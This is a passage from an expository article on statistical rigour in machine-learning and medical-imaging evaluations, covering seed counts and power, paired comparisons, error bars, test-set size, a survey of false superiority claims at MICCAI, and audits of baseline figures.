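The proposed test also needs many runs. To keep both false positives and missed improvements at 5%, with a true winning probability of 75%, the number of runs per method must be at least

((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × 0.25))² = 28.9,

so 29. If the true probability is 55%, the 0.25 becomes 0.05 and the requirement exceeds 700.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a new method leads a baseline by 0.5 points, and each method has three runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3²/3 + 0.3²/3), or 0.245 points. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or 0.68 points, on either side. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 1.18 points.

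Power is the chance that a test detects a gain of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, a simple formula gives the number of runs per method as

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.3 / 0.5)² = 5.6,

or six after rounding up. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. Allowing for the fact that researchers must estimate it from the same runs raises the answer to seven. With three runs per method, the power is only about 35%, so two out of three such experiments would miss a real gain of 0.5 points. Those that did detect it would tend to exaggerate it, because a measured lead usually has to be larger than the true one to reach significance.

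The next table generalises the calculation. All values are in standard deviations of a single run.

| Runs per method | 95% interval extends either side by | Gain detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends at least ten seeds per configuration, and 30 or more for small effects. By this table, ten seeds are enough to detect a gain somewhat larger than one standard deviation, which would be about 0.13 points for the supervised ResNet-50 in Picard's study. Seed variation is therefore a minor problem for large gains on ImageNet, such as the 4.3 points from a better training recipe, but a serious one for small gains on small datasets.

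### Three-seed comparisons in 2026

Three seeds are still a common choice, and some recent papers interpret the results carefully. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) studies a network that processes an image as a series of crops. One optional component blurs the edges of wide crops. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the network scored 85.13% in a single run with this component and 85.90% without it.

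Li and colleagues then trained both versions with three seeds in a slightly different set-up, on one GPU instead of three. The blurring version, which had scored lower in the single runs, now led by 0.100 points, with a 95% interval from −0.622 to 0.822. They correctly write that this does not establish equal performance. The interval includes differences large enough to matter in either direction, so the repeated runs do not settle whether blurring helps or hurts.

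However, repeated runs do not remove confounds. On a dataset of car models, the complete system beat the original network by an average of 2.44 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.60. But the complete system had received extra training. When both networks trained for another 30 epochs on the same schedule, the lead was only 0.76 points.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer effect in *Gaze World Model*. Their network watches a video and detects when a person's gaze moves from one target to another. In training, it also learns to predict features of future frames. Across three seeds, this extra objective raised average precision by 1.9 points, from 73.4 to 75.3, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases. The p-value of 0.04 supports a gain, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.7 points.

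On F1, another measure of detection, the gain was 1.1 points with a p-value of 0.17, which Zhang and colleagues describe as not significant. They tested four measures in all. With Holm's correction for multiple tests, the earlier result with a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant either, because it would have to be below 0.025. The improvements in locating the person's gaze on two datasets, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.007, would still be significant. The score of 76.1 in their main table comes from a selected network and is about one standard deviation above the three-seed average. That difference hardly affects their lead of almost ten points over the strongest competitor, but it would matter for a lead of one point.

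A fixed rule for significance can be less strict than it looks. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a paper on modelling droplets, calls a difference between two methods significant only if it exceeds twice their pooled standard deviation. With the paper's three seeds per method, that threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, and the usual 5% level would require a difference of 2.3 standard deviations. The paper correctly concludes from its null results that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

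### When pairing helps

Pairing gives both methods the same data split in each repetition, as in the five-run example in the first section, and where possible the same order of training examples. How much it helps depends on how closely the two methods' scores are related. If both methods have standard deviation *σ* and their scores have correlation *ρ*, the difference between paired runs has standard deviation

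*σ* × √(2(1 − *ρ*)).

With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, this is 0.42 for unrelated runs and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.8. (Bouthillier and colleagues add the two standard deviations for unpaired runs, which would give 0.6, but for independent runs it is the variances that add.)

They recommend pairing when in doubt because they say it does no harm, but with very few runs it can widen the confidence interval. Three pairs give only three differences to estimate the spread from, so the interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way, instead of 2.78 without pairing. In the example with a gain of 0.5 points, pairing unrelated runs would widen the interval from ±0.68 to ±1.05, while pairing runs with a correlation of 0.8 would narrow it to ±0.47. With three runs per method, pairing narrows the interval on average only if the correlation is above about 0.6, but with ten runs a correlation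 of 0.15 is enough.

In one comparison from Li and colleagues' results, pairing the runs by seed made the interval wider. The two versions had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.38 points on ImageNet-R. Treating the runs as unpaired would give an interval of about ±0.85 points, but the paired interval is ±1.75 because the seeds that gave high scores for one version happened to give low scores for the other.

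Two networks with different architectures get unrelated starting weights even from the same seed number, so sharing a seed does not by itself make their runs a useful pair. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about networks trained on different images. It compares methods on four matched seeds, and even if one method won on all four, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2/16, or 12.5%. The paper therefore treats an interval that excludes zero as a sign that its four runs agree, not as proof of a general difference.

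### What "±" in a table can mean

Suppose three runs score 80.0, 80.3 and 80.6. The average is 80.3, and a paper could correctly print any of these after it:

| Quantity | Value after "±" |
|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 0.17 |
| Population standard deviation (divides by the number of runs) | 0.24 |
| Sample standard deviation (divides by one less) | 0.30 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.75 |

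The largest value is more than four times the smallest. The sample standard deviation estimates the spread between future runs better than the population version does, and with three runs it is 1.22 times as large. Three runs still give a very imprecise estimate. If their sample standard deviation is 0.30, the 95% interval for the true one is about 0.16 to 1.9.

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which researchers should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation it covers. The paper reports averages and best results over three seeds, without error bars.

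The choice of which results to pool can affect a standard deviation even more than the choice of formula. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) adapt CLIP to seven datasets using a few photographs per class, with three seeds per dataset. They warn that some of their summary files pool all 21 results, so the standard deviation includes differences between datasets. For one version of their method, average accuracy ranges from 40.5% on aircraft models to 96.2% on flowers. The pooled standard deviation would be about 19 points, although no dataset has a standard deviation above 1.4 points across seeds. Their main table therefore omits the "±" from averages over datasets. To measure variation between runs, they average the seven datasets within each seed and compare the three averages.

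They are less careful in the main text, where they call some methods statistically indistinguishable because the scores fall within the variation between seeds. In the appendix, they acknowledge that they have no significance or equivalence tests and that standard deviations do not establish equivalence.

Their seeds can also change which photographs the network learns from, so the spread in scores partly reflects the choice of data. With four photographs per class, the new method scored 27.5% on aircraft models absent from training, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The standard method scored 15.0%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, so a single run of it would have been almost useless as a baseline.

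### The cost of repeated runs

The main argument against using many seeds is the computation required. One ImageNet run of Li and colleagues' network takes about 210 GPU-hours, so seven runs each of two such methods would take 2,940 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues report single runs on ImageNet. Picard estimates that repeating his ImageNet experiment with networks trained from scratch would need 50 to 100 times as much computation. Few groups could repeat the pretraining of the largest models even once.

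Few recent figures show how many vision papers repeat their runs. Picard wrote in 2021 that papers almost never combined results from several runs. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) cites an analysis of 10,963 machine-learning studies in healthcare, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation. Those studies come from reviews published between 2010 and 2023, and many did not involve images.

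Researchers who can do only a limited number of runs can still use them better. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying the data split and the seed together instead of repeating the same split. Eve and colleagues measured how much repeated splits help when each one sets aside 20% of the data for testing. By a standard approximation, 20 splits reduce noise as much as a test set about four times as large, and no number of splits can do better than a test set five times as large. But in their experiments on tissue images and text, 20 splits reduced noise as much as a test set up to about 11 times as large. They also propose a way to estimate from the first few splits whether more would help, so that researchers can stop early.

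Their calculation covers only the noise from testing on a limited number of examples, not real differences in quality between the trained networks, so it does not show that 20 splits reduce the effect of seeds elevenfold. Researchers also cannot make new splits on benchmarks whose organisers withhold the test labels. Where they can, the results are harder to compare with published scores on the standard split.

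Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can at least repeat that stage. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026), which adapts pretrained vision models to new datasets, reports averages and standard deviations over five to ten complete runs. These runs, like those in Picard's ImageNet experiment, do not capture variation from pretraining.

Many papers save computation by repeating only their own method. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026), for instance, uses three seeds for its own system and for the baselines it retrains when this takes similar compute, but gives a single score for each model it downloads. A single score is reasonable for someone choosing between finished models, because a downloaded model does not change, but it is much weaker evidence about the training methods. If three runs of a new method have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the baseline has the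 same unknown true spread but only one run, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods is about ±1.5 points, more than twice as wide as with three runs of each.

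## How often published claims of superiority could be chance

Training a network many times shows how much its score depends on the random seed, but researchers usually score every run on the same test images. Other images could rank the methods differently. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often chance in the choice of test images could explain the claims of superiority in medical imaging papers.

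### The error from a finite test set

Suppose a new classifier gets 450 of 500 test images right (90%) and an older one gets 440 right (88%), a lead of ten images. The new one is right on 30 images that the old one gets wrong, and the old one is right on 20 that the new one gets wrong, so they differ in correctness on 10% of the images.

If two classifiers differ on a share *d* of *n* images and the lead is *g*, the standard error of the lead is

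√((*d* − *g*²) / *n*).

The standard error here is √((0.10 − 0.0004) / 500), or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the older classifier could well be equally good on the whole population of such images. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 images.

Training with more seeds cannot eliminate this error. If both teams trained their classifiers a thousand times and averaged the scores, they would know precisely how the two methods compare on these 500 images, but not how they compare on other images. Retraining averages out only the part of the error that comes from images on which a method's answer changes from run to run. If that part made up half of the variance, endless retraining would lower the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.0. Drawing new splits helps more, but as Eve and colleagues note, some error remains because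 the collection is finite.

Most of the spread in test scores between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds and divided the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that the variance in the networks' true accuracy is about 20 times smaller than the variance in their test scores. This holds for fully trained networks tested on the same kind of images they were trained on. Some seeds do produce better networks when training is short or when the test images differ in kind from the training images.

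### The survey of medical imaging papers

Christodoulou and colleagues surveyed the 2023 proceedings of MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference. They searched the titles and abstracts of the 730 accepted papers for "classification" or "segmentation" and removed those whose main task was something else, which left 347. Two researchers read each paper independently, and two others settled disagreements.

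More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, usually with the best score in bold. The team could base its probability estimate only on papers that had a separate test set, stated its size, and gave accuracy or Dice scores for at least two methods.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers surveyed | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
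| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead of the best method over the runner-up | 1 point of accuracy | 1 point of Dice |
| Papers in the probability estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Estimated probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Estimated probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

A claim counts as false if the runner-up is actually as good or better. The 86% figure for classification is 37 of 43 papers. If those 43 are a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval is about 73% to 93%.

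### How the probability is calculated

For classification, the calculation starts from the number of images that only one method classifies correctly, which in the example is 30 for the new classifier and 20 for the older one. Before the results are known, all combinations of the underlying rates are assumed to be equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one, with parameters 31, 21 and 452. A computer draws many sets of shares from this distribution, and the older classifier's share is at least as large as the new one's in about 8% of them.

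The result is the probability that the new method is no better, given its lead. It cannot exceed 50%, because the new method scored higher. With this neutral starting point, it is numerically close to a one-sided p-value, which is instead the probability of a lead at least this large if the new method were no better.

For segmentation, each test image has its own Dice score. If the scores of methods A and B have standard deviations *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ across images and correlation *r*, the standard error of the lead is

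√((*s*ᴬ² + *s*ᴮ² − 2*r* *s*ᴬ*s*ᴮ) / *n*).

Dividing the lead by its standard error gives a *t* statistic, which determines the probability of a false claim. With 62 images, a lead of one point, a correlation of 0.67 and standard deviations of 12 points, the standard error is 1.2 points and the probability is 21%. If the standard deviations are 3 points instead, the probability is 0.1%.

### Why classification fared worse

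Classification papers had eight times as many test images as segmentation papers but weaker evidence, because each image is scored only as right or wrong. At 90% accuracy, the standard deviation across images is 30 percentage points. A Dice score summarises thousands of voxels and usually varies much less from image to image.

El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, measured this variation with nnU-Net. The standard deviation was 2.8 points for the hippocampus, an easy structure, and 11.9 points for brain tumours. A 95% confidence interval one point wide requires 100 to 200 scans when the standard deviation is about 3 points, and more than 1,000 for harder tasks. Classification typically requires about 10,000 images.

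Christodoulou and colleagues explain the difference by counting every voxel as one bit of information. This exaggerates the advantage, since neighbouring voxels tend to be wrong together. For a single method, 62 tumour scans with El Jurdi's spread give a standard error of 1.5 points, slightly larger than the error from 500 classified images at 90% accuracy. The advantage depends on how consistently a method performs from scan to scan.

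Counting images can also overstate how much information a test set provides. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) examines a test set of 24 tissue slides, four of which contain 70% of the annotated pixels. Those four slides dominate a score pooled over all pixels. The pooled score is therefore only about as precise as one from six equally weighted slides, and the interval for the F1 score is roughly ±0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

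Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that, for a one-point lead, bringing the probability of a false claim of superiority below 5% would require at least 4,000 test images in classification and about 620 in segmentation.

### The assumption about shared errors

The weakest part of the classification estimate is the overlap between the two methods' correct answers. Papers report accuracies such as 90% and 88%, but not how many images both methods got right. The team therefore trained five architectures on 12 medical tasks, found that two models were both right on a median of 67% of images, and assumed this value for every paper.

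Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 88% cannot both be right on only 67% of the images. Their errors cover at most 10% + 12% = 22% of the images, so both must be right on at least 78%. In such cases, the team used the nearest possible value, here 78%, which means the two methods never fail on the same image. They then differ on 22% of the images instead of 10%, and the probability of a false claim rises from 8% to 17%. The same happens for every pair of methods with an average accuracy above 83.5%.

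Real classifiers share many errors, because some images are hard for all of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, whereas independent errors would give 62%. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that, among the same models, the less accurate model of a pair was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of the images in every pair, and on less than 5% in three quarters of the pairs. The adjusted calculation for accuracies of 90% and 88% requires 10%, which means that the two models share no errors. Medical classifiers trained on few images may disagree more than ImageNet models, but they are unlikely to share no errors at all.

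The adjustment errs in the other direction for weak classifiers. With accuracies of 62% and 60%, the assumed 67% is too high, so it drops to 60%. The new method then gets right every image that the older one does, so a two-point lead on 500 images looks almost certain to be real.

Christodoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis with overlaps of 47% and 83% and reached similar conclusions. But the results don't change for pairs averaging above 91.5%, because the original overlap and both alternatives end up at the same minimum.

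The finding that most classification claims have more than a 5% probability of being false probably holds even with a more realistic overlap between the methods' errors. The median case is a one-point lead on 500 images. At accuracies of 90% and 89%, the probability of a false claim is 31% if the methods share no errors and 24% if they differ on 10% of the images. It falls below 5% only if they differ on fewer than about 2%. However, the reported share of claims above 30% is likely to be too high if many of the papers report accuracies in this range.

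The segmentation estimate assumes values for the correlation between methods and for the standard deviations. The correlation of 0.67 is the median among 19 competing methods in a ten-task challenge. Many papers instead compare an existing network with a version that adds one component, and those two should have more similar scores. With a correlation of 0.9, the 21% in the earlier example falls to 7%. The standard deviations are mostly estimates because only five segmentation papers reported one for an independent test set.

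The method for filling in these standard deviations comes from *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by largely the same team. The team used a quadratic curve to predict the standard deviation from the average Dice score, and checked the resulting intervals against data from 56 earlier MICCAI challenges. One of the paper's three reviewers recommended a weak rejection because the team had not measured how closely the predictions matched the true values. The same reviewer objected that the analysis ignored variation between training runs. Another reviewer criticised the restriction to one year of one conference, and the team replied that screening takes hours per paper.

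### What the percentages do and don't mean

The headline figure of 86% is the share of classification papers with more than a 5% probability of a false claim, not the share of claims that are false. The expected share of false claims is between 19% and 38%, given that 58% of the papers have a probability between 30% and 50%, another 28% have one between 5% and 30%, and the rest are below 5%. For segmentation, the same calculation gives 9% to 23%. Even on the study's own assumptions, most top-ranked methods really are better than the runner-up on images of the same kind, though often by a different margin from the published one.

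The formulas also apply to only one test set at a time. If a method leads by one point on each of five independent test sets, and the chance of a false claim is 24% on each, the chance of a false claim across all five together is only about 6%.

However, the calculation assumes the reported scores are sound, so it cannot detect unequal tuning or test-set feedback. If a lead comes from unequal tuning, a larger test set will only measure that lead more precisely. Christodoulou and colleagues discuss overfitting to the test set and data leakage as major causes of false claims, and write that their results reveal how pervasive these failures are. Their results cannot show this, because the calculation would give the same probability for a fair comparison with the same scores.

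Chance and unfair tuning therefore require different remedies. Researchers needed an ablation rather than more test scans to show that U-Mamba's gain did not come from its Mamba layers.

### Surveys of other papers

Medical journals are not much better than the conference at reporting uncertainty. El Jurdi and colleagues checked 133 papers on three-dimensional segmentation from three journals in 2022, and only 11 gave a confidence interval or standard error.

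There is much less evidence on reporting in general computer vision. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten read ten papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of CVPR, a leading vision conference. They were the five most cited papers and five chosen at random from the 200 most cited. None reported uncertainty or a significance test, although seven had public code. This shows that a paper could be influential without reporting either, but a sample of ten papers read by one person can't establish how common the omission was.

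The medical percentages do not apply to ImageNet, because its test set is 100 times as large as the median in medical classification. If two models differ on 15% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.17 percentage points, so a one-point gain is almost six standard errors.

Such gains can still fail to carry over to other kinds of images. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of pretraining a ResNet-50 without labels, most of which had improved on their predecessors by about one point.

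| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |

These three methods came first, second and third on both ImageNet and the new test set of similar photographs. On artistic renditions and sketches, MoCo came first of the 12, while DINO and SwAV dropped to seventh and eighth. Gaps of 5 to 7 points on tens of thousands of images are far too large to be sampling error.

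### Audits of baseline figures

A lead also depends on the baseline's score being right, and checking that score requires comparing many papers. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) tried to make this comparison for pruning, which shrinks a network by removing some of its weights. It combined results from 81 papers, but they had so few benchmarks and measures in common that it could hardly determine how much the field had progressed in three decades. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) reports that several pruning papers also used severely suboptimal training settings.

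Research on graphs, such as citation networks or molecules, has more comparable data. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% include at least one result that is significantly worse than one an earlier paper had reported for the same method.

A paper counts if even one of its results had a significantly better earlier value, so papers with long tables are more likely to count. Of the individual results, 16.8% had such a value. At that rate, a paper with six independent results would have a 67% chance of including at least one. Any difference counts as significant when neither paper gives a standard deviation, and Ritzert does not correct for multiple comparisons. Some of the better values may come from lucky runs or from variants of a method with the same name.

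But the differences are often large. In 38.5% of cases, replacing the paper's figure with the best published one would close at least half the gap between that method and the best result known for the dataset.
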